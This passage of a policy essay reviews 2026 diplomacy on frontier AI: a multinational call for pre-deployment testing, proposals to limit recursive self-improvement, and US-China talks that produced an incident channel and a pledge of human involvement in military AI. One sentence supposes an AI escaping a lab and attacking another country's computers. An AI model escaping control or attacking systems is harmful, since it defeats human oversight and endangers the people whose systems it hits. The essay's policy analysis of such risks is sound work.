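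Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission went a little further on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept compulsory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the Netherlands, but not the United States or China. This institution would resemble the IAEA more than Baruch's authority, because it could call a meeting but couldn't forbid a launch. If the thresholds came early enough, though, a meeting might give governments time to act.

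A week later, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but thought it inadequate. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked countries to push companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe. He also asked countries to invest in hardware verification so that a deal between the United States and China would be possible. That investment would be useful even to governments that reject the limits, because the technology takes years to develop and leaders who suddenly wanted an agreement couldn't wait for it.

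The United States and China, the two governments that could make the most difference, have talked more than they have agreed. At a summit in Beijing in May, they decided to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first session had taken place by late September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

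Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Washington that month. They agreed to hold another session in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese version refers to AI. Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so an American statement about superintelligence may not refer to machines that surpass people.

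An incident channel could be valuable. If an AI escaped from a Chinese lab and began attacking American computers, officials in Beijing could use the channel to explain that the attack wasn't an act of war. But the channel provides no way to verify what either country's labs are doing. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi's call commits neither country to anything until somebody defines human control, and both leaders could repeat it while their labs automated the rest of their research.

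At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

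The military agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so a lab could launch a self-improving AI without breaking it. The guardrails might eventually cover a launch, but the two governments would have to define them and agree on how to check them. In September 2025, former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI may cross, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By 5 December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed on any such limit for self-improving AI.
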